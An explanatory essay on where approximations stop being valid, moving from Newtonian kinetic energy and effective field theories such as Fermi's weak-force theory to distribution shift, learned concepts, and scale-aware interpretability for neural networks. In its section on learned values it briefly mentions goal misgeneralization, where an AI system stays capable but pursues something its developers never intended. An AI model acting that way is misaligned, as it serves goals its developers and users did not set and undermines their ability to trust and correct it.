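# Regimes of validity for learned concepts and where they break out of distribution

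## What it means for a concept to have limits of validity

The regime of validity of a theory or concept is the set of situations in which its answers are accurate to within a stated tolerance. Physicists often use the idea because most of their theories are accurate only over some range of speeds, distances or energies. Machine learning has a similar but messier problem. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it learns concepts from examples. Those concepts work on inputs like the examples and on some inputs quite unlike them, but fail on others. Physicists can sometimes calculate in advance where a theory will fail, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a neural network's concepts.

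### Newton's formula for kinetic energy

Kinetic energy is the energy a body has because it is moving. Newtonian mechanics gives it as ½mv², where m is the mass and v the speed. Einstein's special relativity gives it as (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ stands for 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The two expressions look nothing alike, but a standard piece of algebra, the binomial expansion, connects them. Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Energy at (Very) High Speeds* applies it to γ:

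γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Subtract 1, multiply by mc² and take out the common factor, and the result is

kinetic energy = ½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c² + …)

Newton's formula is the first term. It leaves out the terms after the 1 in the bracket, whose size depends only on the ratio of v to c.

At ordinary speeds, the error in Newton's formula for kinetic energy is very small. Bucknell University's *Relativistic Energy* gives the example of an 8 kg bowling ball rolling at 10 metres per second, which has 400 joules of kinetic energy by Newton's formula and 400.00000000000033 by Einstein's. At a tenth of the speed of light Newton's answer is 0.75% too low, and at half the speed of light it is 19% too low. The error grows steadily with speed, so where the formula stops being valid depends on how much error is acceptable.

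| Acceptable error | Newton's formula holds up to |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 c |
| 1% | 0.115 c (about 34,600 km/s) |
| 0.1% | 0.037 c |
| one part in a million | 0.0012 c (about 350 km/s) |

At low speeds, the error grows with the square of the speed, so making the tolerance a hundred times stricter lowers the limit by a factor of ten.

Anyone who has the relativistic formula can calculate this table without experiments on fast-moving objects. Physicists call a theory "effective" when it describes one range of scales accurately and leaves out what happens at finer ones. Its breakdown scale is where the corrections become as large as the leading answer, and physicists can sometimes estimate that scale from within the theory, without having a better one. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) stresses that such a theory is approximate by nature because it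 applies only within its domain of validity.

### A definition by tolerance

The kinetic-energy case generalizes. Suppose a concept gives an answer for each input x. Let e(x) be the distance between that answer and the right one, and let δ be the largest acceptable error. The concept's regime of validity is the set of inputs for which e(x) ≤ δ. *The Relation Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2018) uses nearly the same criterion to define agreement between two theories. They agree about an event if their predictions differ by less than an acceptable error, and they agree over a set of events if they agree about every event in it.

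A regime of validity has to be defined for a particular predicted quantity, because the same approximation can be valid for one quantity and not for another. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) defines a separate valid domain for each quantity that a model predicts. One of its examples is a weight on a spring in a thick fluid. If the fluid damps the motion strongly enough, one can drop the weight's inertia from the equations and still predict its position well. With a tolerance of 0.05, the simplified position is acceptable until ε, which measures inertia against damping, reaches about 0.065. But the real weight starts from rest, while the simplified one is already moving at the first instant, and the resulting error in velocity is at least 1 however small ε becomes. The approximation therefore has no regime of validity for velocity as long as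 the first instant counts.

The range over which an approximation can be guaranteed in advance is usually smaller than the range over which it holds. In this example, Nee and colleagues also derived a bound on the error in position, which guarantees the tolerance without anyone having to solve the full equations, but only up to an ε of about 0.026. Between 0.026 and 0.065, the approximation still meets the tolerance, but the bound cannot establish that it does.

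Some inputs lie outside a concept's regime of validity however much error we tolerate, because the concept has no definite meaning for them. The pressure of a fluid, for example, is a useful quantity for a bucket of water but means very little for a handful of molecules, where fluctuations swamp it. Curiel (2019), in *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories*, therefore asks that a theory's quantities both obey its equations and be well defined and stable within its regime.

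Curiel also argues that knowledge of a theory's regime is part of its content and can't be read off the equations alone. It depends on knowing which instruments suit which measurements, and which approximations are safe for which questions. The forum post *Always know where your abstractions break* says more bluntly of everyday and political ideas that someone who does not know an idea's limits does not understand it. This is a problem for machine learning because a network's weights are the counterpart of the equations, but they come without the body of practice from which a physicist learns when to stop trusting the equations.

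### Training, generalization and shift

In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the word "cat". The network produces an answer, a loss function scores how bad the answer is, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. Repeating this many times lowers the average loss on the training examples, called the empirical risk. Engineers want a low expected loss over all the data that could come from the same source. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats the empirical risk as a practical stand-in for this expected loss, since nobody can collect the whole population of data. A network generalizes when it does well on inputs it was not trained on.

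The "same source" is the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples come. If all the photographs were taken during the day, night scenes are very unlikely or impossible under this distribution, so they are out of distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in use.

Statisticians sort shifts by what changes:

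- In **covariate shift** the inputs change, while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, does not.
- In **label shift**, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls prior probability shift, the labels change in frequency, while the examples of each label look as they did before. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same. Here p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not.
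- In **concept shift** the relation itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different label. The textbook's example is the American word for a soft drink, which depends on the region. Here p(y | x) changes and p(x) does not.

The term "concept shift" is unfortunate because "concept" here means the relation between inputs and correct labels in the world, rather than anything inside the network. This relation can change while the network stays the same, and the network then becomes wrong on inputs whose correct labels have changed.

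In an extreme case of concept shift, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the photographs stay the same. Inspecting the photographs could not reveal the change. According to the textbook, learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. Any claim to know the limits of a learned concept therefore rests on an assumption, stated or not, about which changes can happen.

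Covariate shift is easier to handle, within limits. The usual correction weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training, so that rare examples which have become common count for more. The correction fails when an input can occur in use but had no chance of occurring in training, because its weight would be infinite. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues work that bounds a model's error on new data by its error on the old data plus a measure of the shift. These bounds apply to the average error over the new distribution, whereas a regime of validity is a set of particular inputs. For example, a medical model with an average error of 1% may make nearly all its mistakes on one kind of patient.

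### Why the regime is not the training distribution

A concept can be valid far outside the range of the data it came from. Kinetic energy is an example. In 1722 Willem 's Gravesande dropped weights into a block of clay and found that the depth of the dent grew with the square of the impact speed. A weight that falls a few metres lands at less than ten metres per second, but the formula his results supported is accurate to 1% at speeds more than a million times higher.

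Nee and colleagues produced a small version of this with neural networks trained to predict an energy gap in a textbook model of two electrons on two sites. The gap depends on how readily the electrons hop between the sites and how strongly they repel each other. The repulsion ranged from 0.5 to 2 in a fixed unit during training and from 20 to 200 in the test. Over 16 repeated fits, a plain network was typically off by 52.3% in the test range. A network of the same design was off by 0.0768% when it received only the ratio of hopping to repulsion and its output was multiplied by the overall energy scale.

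The second network did so well because, in terms of the ratio, the test inputs did not differ from the training data at all. How far an input lies from the training data depends on how the input is described, and one that is far away under one description can be within the training range under another. But the network did not find the ratio itself; the experimenters supplied it from their knowledge of physics. Nobody has an equivalent description to supply for a concept like "honest".

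A learned concept can also fail on inputs from its training distribution. A classifier that is right on 99% of fresh examples from that distribution is still wrong on 1% of them. If those errors cluster, a whole recognizable kind of input can fall outside the concept's regime of validity despite being in distribution.

### What it means for a network to have learned a concept

Engineers mostly do not choose the concepts that a network forms. *From Found to Designed* (2026) says that researchers discover a language model's concepts after training instead of designing them beforehand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that was trained only to classify images and formed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies because they helped it recognize cars.

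*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists think must be going on inside a network for such a description to be true, and finds that their requirements differ. An internal state may carry information about something, that information may be relevant to the task, it may be in a format that later stages could easily read, and those stages may actually use it. Researchers often test for a readable format with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off the network's internal activity. A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To find out, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

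A learned concept here is a distinction or quantity that a trained model computes and uses, whether or not it matches a human word. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which includes only hidden variables whose values correspond to attributes that people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. That definition is convenient for building tools, but it leaves out much that may drive a model's behaviour. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that language models develop concepts that do not match existing human categories.

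An experiment on the concept "opposite" shows that the requirement of use has consequences. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied how four language models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families infer a word relation from a few examples in a prompt. They searched separately for the components that cause the answer and for those whose activity stays similar across prompt formats when the relation is the same. The top five components of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models.

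They then added each kind of activity back into a Llama model that was about to translate "salty" into French, to see whether it would give the opposite instead. With activity from ordinary English prompts, the components that drive answers raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With activity from multiple-choice prompts, the same components mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The format-independent components raised "sweet" by 49 points with activity from ordinary prompts and by 35 with activity from multiple-choice prompts. So these models contain a fairly general concept of opposites, but the concept that mostly drives their answers is partly specific to the kind of prompt, which narrows its regime of validity. The study covers seven word relations in models that are now old, and the split may differ for other relations or newer models.

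### Limits of learned values

Judging that a concept has failed requires a standard, and learned concepts do not always come with one. For example, people sometimes see faces in electric outlets. Baker and colleagues point out that if a brain region responded identically to faces and outlets, one could say that it carries information about "faces or things that look like faces", in which case responding to an outlet would not be an error. It would be an error only relative to a job, such as finding other people. Human purposes supply the standard for "face", whereas measurement supplies it for kinetic energy.

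A learned value is a learned concept that steers what a system does. Developers train AI systems on human judgments about which behaviour is helpful, honest or harmful, and the system learns some concept that roughly reproduces those judgments on the training examples. In cases far from those examples, people may disagree about the right answer or have none. A system can also remain fully capable in such cases while pursuing something its developers never intended, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Can anyone know the limits of such a concept before crossing them, as physicists sometimes know the limits of a theory?

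## How physical theories mark where they stop applying

Physicists can sometimes use a theory itself to estimate the scale at which it breaks down, because many theories give a leading answer followed by a series of corrections that grow in a regular way as experiments approach the theory's limit. Einstein's formula supplied the corrections to Newton's kinetic energy. Nobody had an equivalent formula for the weak nuclear force when Enrico Fermi proposed his theory of it in 1933, but physicists can show from Fermi's theory alone that it must fail at high energies.

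### Building an effective theory

An effective theory starts with a choice of energy range. High energies correspond to short distances, so a theory for low energies leaves out fine detail. Particle physicists also give masses and momenta in units of energy. A gigaelectronvolt (GeV) is slightly more than the mass of a proton, and a megaelectronvolt (MeV) is a thousandth of a GeV.

The next step is to write the theory using only particles light enough for experiments in that range to produce. Heavier particles still have some influence, because quantum mechanics allows one to appear for an instant in the middle of a process that lacks the energy to make it permanently. Low-energy experiments cannot resolve such a brief event, so the light particles appear to interact at a single point. Physicists therefore replace the heavy particle with point interactions among the light ones and set the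 strengths of those interactions to account for its influence. They can calculate these strengths if they know the finer theory, and otherwise they measure them.

There are infinitely many possible point interactions, so the last step is to rank them. Maltoni (2025) describes the usual method, power counting, in *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders*. The more complicated an interaction is, the more powers of a heavy scale Λ appear in the denominator of its constant, and its effect at energy E is smaller by the same power of E/Λ. If this ratio, the expansion parameter, is 0.1, second-order terms contribute about 1% of the leading answer and fourth-order terms about 0.01%, as long as their numerical coefficients are not large. Someone who needs 1% accuracy can then ignore all but a few of the constants.

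The procedure relies on the decoupling theorem of Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone. At momenta p far below a heavy particle's mass M, the particle only shifts constants that the theory already has and adds corrections of order p²/M². Chen (2023), in *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?*, gives the everyday parallel of describing how heat flows through an object, which requires its temperature and conductivity but not the motion of its molecules. Decoupling also means, as Chen points out, that two theories that are indistinguishable in low-energy experiments may rest on very different physics at high energies, so a theory's success within its range is poor evidence about what lies beyond it.

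Calculations also need a cutoff. To find the probability of a process, physicists add up contributions from all the ways it could happen, including those with brief, very high-energy intermediate states, and the total often comes out infinite. *Higgs Physics* (Willenbrock, 1996) describes the modern remedy of adding up contributions only up to a chosen energy, the cutoff. Extra interactions represent everything above the cutoff, and experiments determine their unknown constants. Some theories, called renormalizable, need only a finite number of constants however accurate the calculation. Others need new constants at every order of the calculation. Physicists once thought this was a fatal defect, since no finite number of experiments could determine them all, but only the first few matter at low energies.

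Maltoni notes that a non-renormalizable theory contains information about the energy at which it fails, while a renormalizable theory does not. The Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, is renormalizable. Physicists expect it to fail at some energy, but they can't determine that energy from its equations.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

The weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In beta decay a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, and Fermi treated this as an interaction of four particles at one point. The same theory describes how a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays into an electron and two neutrinos. The Fermi constant G_F sets the strength of the interaction. The theory gives the muon's decay rate as G_F²m⁵/192π³, where m is the muon's mass, so physicists can calculate G_F from the muon's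 measured lifetime of 2.2 microseconds without knowing what produces the interaction. The result is about 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻².

Physicists now know that a particle called the W boson, with a mass M_W of about 80.4 GeV, carries the force. In the full theory, the amplitude for such a process (the quantity whose square gives the probability) contains the factor g²/(q² − M_W²), which comes from the W's propagator. Here g is the strength with which the W couples to other particles, and q is the energy and momentum that it carries. When q² is much smaller than M_W², one can expand the factor in powers of their ratio, as Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022) do in *Bottoms Up*:

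g²/(q² − M_W²) = −(g²/M_W²) × (1 + q²/M_W² + q⁴/M_W⁴ + …)

The leading term does not depend on q at all, which is what makes the interaction look like a single point. Matching this term to Fermi's theory gives

G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²)

In muon decay, q cannot exceed the muon's mass of 0.106 GeV, so the first correction, q²/M_W², is at most about two parts in a million, and Fermi's theory is an excellent approximation. At q = 40 GeV, the first correction is about 25%. Adding up the whole series shows that Fermi's amplitude is then 25% too low, and the probability, which depends on the amplitude squared, is more than 40% too low. If a 1% error in the amplitude is acceptable, the theory holds up to about 8 GeV.

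When q reaches M_W, every term in the bracket equals 1, and adding more terms no longer improves the answer. Fermi's theory therefore breaks down at the mass of the particle it leaves out, the W boson.

### Probabilities above one

Physicists could not use this expansion to find the limit before they knew about the W. They could, however, check whether Fermi's theory contradicts itself. The amplitude for two particles to scatter off each other grows in this theory as G_F E², where E is the energy of the collision. Since probabilities cannot exceed one, a requirement known as unitarity, the amplitude has a ceiling. Willenbrock sets the leading term equal to the ceiling and solves for the energy, which gives

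E = √(√2π/G_F) ≈ 600 GeV

At higher energies, the later terms would have to be as large as the leading one to keep the total under the ceiling. Every term would then matter, and because each has its own unknown constant, the theory would predict nothing.

Bechtle and colleagues put this energy near 300 GeV, and Maltoni puts it at about 875 GeV. All three estimates are multiples of 1/√G_F (293 GeV) and differ only in the numerical factor, which depends on the exact condition each author imposes.

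All of them are far above 80 GeV, where the theory fails. A theory must be wrong at energies where it predicts impossible probabilities, but it may also be wrong at much lower energies, so the check gives only an upper bound. Willenbrock attributes the gap to the weakness of the coupling. Combining his formula with the expression for G_F above shows that M_W is g/√(8π) times the limiting energy. The measured value of g is about 0.65, so the W appears at 13% of the limit. If g had been about 5, the W would have appeared at the limit. The check comes closer for particles that interact strongly. For pions, light particles that help to bind atomic nuclei, Willenbrock gets a limit of about 450 MeV, roughly where many new particles begin to appear.

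A more precise measurement of G_F would not have shown where Fermi's theory of the weak force breaks down. As Bechtle and colleagues explain, the breakdown scale cannot be inferred from G_F alone because the coupling is also unknown. A coupling of 0.1 with a W boson mass of 12 GeV gives the same G_F as a coupling of 1 with a mass of 123 GeV, and so the same leading-order predictions at low energies.

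An upper bound can still be very useful. When Willenbrock gave his talk in 1996, physicists had found the W but not the Higgs boson. Without a Higgs boson, the amplitude for W bosons to scatter off each other also grows as G_F E², and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 GeV. Either a particle like the Higgs or a new strong force therefore had to appear by roughly that energy. In 2012, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV, again far below the bound. Once the theory includes the Higgs, this amplitude stops growing and the calculation gives no further limit.

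Precise measurements of other quantities can give a much lower limit for the same theory. Iliopoulos (2025), in *From Many Models to ONE THEORY*, recalls an argument from the 1960s by the Soviet physicists Boris Ioffe and Evgeny Shabalin. The weak force distinguishes left from right, while the strong force, which holds nuclei together, does not. In Fermi's theory with a cutoff Λ, brief weak processes should disturb the energy levels of nuclei by an amount that grows with G_FΛ². The value of G_FΛ² is close to 1 at a cutoff of 300 GeV, but only about one part in ten thousand at 3 GeV. Nuclear measurements had ruled out left-right asymmetry to such precision that the cutoff could be no higher than 2 or 3 GeV. Rare processes involving particles called neutral kaons gave the same limit.

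This seemed absurd, because experiments should already have seen Fermi's theory fail at such energies. According to Iliopoulos, most physicists ignored the problem because they distrusted calculations beyond the leading order. The nuclear part was harmless, because a symmetry argument showed that the largest terms only redefine constants of the strong force. To solve the kaon part, Iliopoulos, Sheldon Glashow and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark in 1970, charm, whose contribution nearly cancels the unwanted terms. Four years later, experimenters found the J/ψ, a particle of about 3.1 GeV that contains a charm quark and its antiparticle. The low limit had been a real sign of missing physics, at about a hundredth of the energy at which probabilities exceed one.

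### Estimating the limit from the size of the corrections

The W's mass determines how fast the corrections to Fermi's theory grow. In principle, someone who measured these corrections precisely enough at low energies could work out the mass without producing a W. Nuclear physicists apply a similar idea to a theory whose corrections they can calculate one order at a time.

Chiral perturbation theory describes pions and nucleons (protons and neutrons) without modeling the quarks and gluons inside them. It expresses a property of the nucleon, such as its mass, as a series in powers of the pion's mass, M. In nature M is about 139 MeV, but physicists who simulate quarks on computers often use a larger M and then extrapolate down to the real value with the theory. They therefore need to know how large M can be before the theory fails.

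Ekström, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for $g_A$ and $m_N$*, write the series for a quantity X as

X = X_ref × Σ c_i Q^i, with Q = M/Λ_B

Here X_ref is the leading answer, the c_i are pure numbers and Λ_B is the breakdown scale. The series stops being useful well before M reaches Λ_B.

Suppose that at a pion mass of 140 MeV the terms are 1, 0.30 and 0.09, each 0.3 times the one before. If all the coefficients are 1, then Q is 0.3 and the breakdown scale is 140/0.3, or about 470 MeV.

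Real coefficients are not all equal to 1, so the estimate is less certain. If each could be anything from ½ to 2, the term 0.30 would only place the breakdown scale between about 230 and 930 MeV. The term 0.09 narrows this to between about 330 and 660 MeV, because it depends on Q² and taking the square root reduces the effect of an unknown coefficient. Higher orders narrow the range further.

A wrong guess at the breakdown scale makes the coefficients grow or shrink from one order to the next. The same terms would need coefficients of 1, 2.1 and 4.6 with a guess of 1,000 MeV, and 1, 0.43 and 0.18 with a guess of 200 MeV. In *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015) built this reasoning into a statistical method. They adapted a Bayesian procedure that other physicists had devised for estimating the error from leaving out the later terms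 of a series. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution for the unknown numbers, called a prior, and update it using data. Here the prior assumes that the coefficients at all orders have a similar typical size.

*Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory* (Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl, 2018) uses the method to derive a probability for each possible breakdown scale. The most probable scales are those that make the coefficients about equally large at every order. The data are the theory's own successive corrections, and experimental results enter only through the constants the theory needs as input.

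### Different limits for different quantities

Ekström and colleagues applied the method to the nucleon's mass and to its axial coupling, which helps determine how fast neutrons undergo beta decay. For the axial coupling, they used two published sets of measured constants.

| Quantity | Breakdown scale (median estimate) | 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Axial coupling, first set of constants | 251 MeV | 201–271 MeV |
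| Axial coupling, second set | 211 MeV | 181–231 MeV |
| Nucleon mass | 491 MeV | 401–551 MeV |

The same theory therefore reaches about twice as far for the mass as for the axial coupling. A simulation with 300 MeV pions is inside the breakdown scale for the mass but outside it for the axial coupling. Even at the real pion mass, the expansion parameter is about 0.28 for the mass but between 0.55 and 0.66 for the axial coupling, so each new order removes less than half of the remaining error in the axial coupling.

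The intervals leave out uncertainty in the measured constants, since Ekström and colleagues used single best values for them. But the estimates were fairly stable. Adding the last available order moved the estimate for the mass from 511 to 491 MeV and the first estimate for the axial coupling from 221 to 251 MeV.

The lower limit probably arises because this version of the theory leaves out the Delta, an excited state of the nucleon only about 290 MeV heavier than the nucleon. Physicists have long attributed a large correction to the axial coupling, proportional to M³, to the Delta. With the formula and the first set of constants that Ekström and colleagues use, this term is about 31% of the leading value at the real pion mass and about three times the leading value at 300 MeV. The corresponding term for the nucleon mass is less than 2% of the leading value at the real pion mass. Ekström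 and colleagues say only that the low limit "appears to be related" to the Delta.

The size of the M³ term also depends on how the theory's constants combine. About nine tenths of the term comes from two constants, c₃ and c₄, which enter as 2c₄ − c₃. Since c₃ is negative, the two contributions add up to 14.7 in the first set. When two nucleons undergo beta decay together, the same constants enter as 2c₄ + c₃ and nearly cancel, leaving 1.4. Because the same constants can produce a large correction to one quantity and a small one to another, someone who knew only that the theory omits a state at 290 MeV could not tell which predictions would be affected most.

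For collisions between two nucleons, several studies put the breakdown scale at about 600 MeV. Melendez and colleagues found this value for the overall probability of scattering, but quantities that depend on the direction of the particles' spins suggested a somewhat higher value. Ekström and colleagues leave open whether a limit found by varying the pion mass also applies to predictions that depend on momentum.

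Physicists can check this kind of estimate without waiting for the theory to fail. Melendez and colleagues calculated an error range at each order and counted how often the next order's result fell inside it. A 68% range should contain that result about 68% of the time. With a breakdown scale of 600 MeV, the ranges for the overall scattering probability passed this test, within the uncertainty expected from so few cases.

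The method failed for some versions of the theory. Each version includes a regulator, a rule that suppresses the forces at very short distances. When the regulator acted over too long a distance, large and small corrections alternated, and the error ranges were too wide at one order and too narrow at the next. In one version, the method assigned much of the probability to breakdown scales so low that the collisions used to estimate them would already have been beyond the theory's limit. This contradiction showed that the statistical assumptions did not fit.

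### The assumption of naturalness

These estimates assume that the coefficients are neither very large nor very small, an assumption physicists call naturalness. Melendez and colleagues say they have "no general proof" of it and therefore test it in each application. Furnstahl and colleagues argue that physicists rely on the assumption anyway, and that writing it down as a prior at least lets them test and revise it.

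Maltoni is more sceptical about its use in the search for new particles. Physicists add point interactions to the Standard Model and measure the strength of each, which is a coefficient divided by a power of Λ. To convert this strength into an energy, they have to assume a value for the coefficient, and Maltoni sees no valid reason to assume that it is close to 1. In Fermi's theory, setting the coefficient to 1 makes G_F equal to 1/Λ², which puts the new physics at 293 GeV, more than three times the mass of the W.

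A related idea, also called naturalness, has a worse record. The Higgs field has a constant value of about 250 GeV throughout space, and brief intermediate processes should change the square of this value by about (Λ/4π)², where Λ is the energy up to which the Standard Model holds. If Λ were 30,000 GeV, this change would be about 90 times the observed square, and the starting value would have to cancel nearly all of it. Willenbrock considered such a fine-tuned cancellation implausible and expected new physics by about 3,000 GeV. The LHC has searched at such energies, and Maltoni reports no evidence in its data of new particles that would explain the Higgs value. Willenbrock's forecast based on naturalness has therefore failed so far, although the forecast based on unitarity in the same talk succeeded.

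Physicists disagree about what to conclude from this failure. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, quote Gian Giudice, who thinks the fine-tuning still needs an explanation. He compares giving up on it to a doctor declaring a patient healed after failing to find the right diagnosis. Rosaler and Harlander lean towards the view that there may be nothing to explain. The starting value and the change it has to cancel both depend on the cutoff used in the calculation. Physicists can choose another cutoff and adjust the starting value to match without changing any prediction. The near-cancellation may therefore come from how they write the theory down.

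Their argument fails if one particular cutoff is physically real. In a crystal, the spacing between atoms sets a true shortest distance, and the starting values at that distance describe something in the material. Rosaler and Harlander doubt that particle physics has an equivalent, although they admit their view needs more mathematical work. Their argument concerns fine-tuning and leaves open whether coefficients should be close to 1. For nucleons, the evidence on that question comes from tests like those of Melendez and colleagues. The assumption that coefficients are close to 1 passes these tests in some versions of the theory and fails them in others.

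### What to believe within the range

Philosophers have long debated whether to believe in the things that successful scientific theories describe, because later theories have replaced many of them. The same question arises for a theory that will fail at some higher energy. Porter Williams and James Fraser, among others, argue that effective theories allow a middle position, which Chen calls effective realism. In her formulation, an entity in an effective theory deserves belief only if it lies within the theory's range of validity and does not depend on arbitrary choices in the calculation, such as the cutoff.

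The second condition excludes some things that appear in the equations. For example, physicists sometimes replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points to keep their calculations finite. For some particles, the grid produces extra "mirror" particles. An effective realist does not believe in these because they are by-products of the grid. The first condition means that the right description depends on the scale. At distances above about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, protons and neutrons explain the results of experiments, and explaining them with individual quarks and gluons becomes unworkable.

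Effective realism has an advantage over older attempts to say which parts of a theory will survive. Critics objected that those attempts could identify the right parts only in hindsight, once a better theory had arrived. But physicists can estimate a theory's range of validity beforehand, and decoupling gives a reason to expect that discoveries at higher energies will leave the description within that range intact.

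Chen mentions that Laura Ruetsche, who formulated a position similar to effective realism, doubts that it can answer the sceptics. Chen's own objection is that effective theories place their particles in a spacetime where distances are exact at every scale, including scales far too small for the theory to describe reliably. By the first condition, an effective realist should not believe in this fine structure, but the theory's explanations depend on it.

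The difficulty is greatest for gravity. Physicists have an effective quantum theory of gravity that works at energies they can reach. It divides the geometry of spacetime into a fixed background and small quantum ripples called gravitons. The background is exact at all distances, and the theory requires it. Chen concludes that this theory gives no believable account of spacetime, even within its own range. She finds effective realism otherwise attractive and does not think this refutes it, but she thinks its defenders need to respond.

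## What carries over from physics to neural networks, and what does not

Fermi's theory breaks down at the mass of the W boson, the particle it leaves out. A neural network's concepts also leave things out, so perhaps a similar calculation could show where they fail. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme for applying the physics to neural networks. They want to describe a network's inner workings with a limit on the error from whatever the description omits. They expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between the physics and neural networks.

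A theory about networks and a concept inside a network have different limits, so either can fail while the other still works. For example, a formula for how signals grow from layer to layer can become inaccurate while the network still recognizes cats. The most exact results so far set limits on theories about networks.

### Finding the parts of an effective theory

Greenspan and colleagues start from renormalization, a procedure for deriving a coarser theory from a detailed one. Physicists average over the finest details, for example by replacing each small block of atoms in a magnet with the block's overall direction. They then adjust the strengths of the remaining interactions to keep the large-scale predictions correct, and repeat both steps many times. An interaction that halves in strength each round has less than a thousandth of its original strength after ten rounds. Physicists call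 an interaction "irrelevant" if it shrinks like this and "relevant" if it grows.

| Part | In Fermi's theory | Possible counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Energy | Noise level, length of text, or strength of a pattern in the network's activity |
| Cutoff | An energy below the W's mass | The finest distinctions the network learned, or the finest an analyst's tool can pick out |
| Relevant features | The four-particle point interaction | Features that strongly affect a chosen behaviour |
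| Small ratio | q²/M_W² | Depth divided by width, for some theories about networks |
| Bound on what was left out | The size of the next correction | A maximum change in the chosen behaviour |

The clearest example of a scale comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Heavy noise hides everything except the overall layout of a picture, and edges and textures return as the noise falls. The noise level therefore orders features from coarse to fine. Language models have no single equivalent. Topic and speaker persist over long stretches of text while grammar changes from word to word, but ordering features by how much text they span may differ from ordering them by their strength in the network's activity. Greenspan and colleagues think that the right scale, if there is one, probably combines several such orderings, and that researchers will have to discover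 it.

One of the two cutoffs they distinguish, the implicit cutoff, is the finest detail the network has learned, given its size, training data and training procedure. They conjecture that this cutoff reflects a hierarchy of features. Their partial evidence is that a network's internal activity varies very little along some directions, as if the network treated them as noise.

An explicit cutoff comes from the tool a researcher uses to inspect the network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents the network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for scientists, which splits into separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. Greenspan and colleagues want the explicit cutoff to match the implicit one, so that the tool neither adds distinctions nor blurs ones that the network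 uses. A badly chosen explicit cutoff makes only the researcher's description wrong, whereas the implicit cutoff limits the network's own concepts, and no tool can recover from a network a distinction it never learned.

Whether a feature is relevant, like a regime of validity, depends on which behaviour researchers choose to predict and how much error they will accept. The goal is then a property that Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales, which means that changes confined to the discarded features cannot move the chosen behaviour by more than a set amount, ε. For example, if the probability of a harmful answer is 0.002 and ε is 0.001, changes to the discarded features alone could not raise that probability above 0.003.

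This would be much stronger than the usual evidence that a description is accurate on average, because it would cover rare and potentially catastrophic cases. But it is still only a goal. Greenspan and colleagues expect to establish it rigorously only in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they warn that the guarantees may weaken in realistic networks. They consider a probabilistic version more achievable than a strict one. Researchers can also test the property by disturbing the discarded features and measuring how much the behaviour changes, but this covers only the disturbances and inputs they try.

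### Depth divided by width

One theory of neural networks does have a small ratio like those in physics, which is the network's depth, L, divided by its width, n. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of computing units, called neurons, in each layer. Engineers set the weights at random before training, so an untrained network's output on a given input is also random. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) calculates the distribution of outputs before and after training.

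The calculation is easiest for infinitely wide layers, because each neuron then adds up infinitely many small random contributions and the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. But this kind of infinitely wide network cannot learn new features. Its hidden layers keep the ones their random initial weights gave them, so the simplest theory leaves out how concepts form.

To put it back, Roberts and Yaida treat 1/n as a small number and write the distribution p as a series:

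p = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …

The first term, p₀, describes the infinitely wide network. The next term adds interactions between neurons and lets features change during training. These corrections build up from layer to layer, so the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n, controls their size. A network with 20 layers of 1,000 neurons has an r of 0.02, and the second-order terms should be about 0.04% of the leading one if their coefficients are close to 1. With 2,000 layers of the same width, r is 2 and the series is useless. Two such networks with different random weights would behave very differently, and no simple theory would describe both.

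The boundary between these cases depends on the network's design. Roberts and Yaida show that adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, moves the boundary to a larger r. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks that predict how strongly atomic nuclei hold together, and also requires the width to be much larger than the depth.

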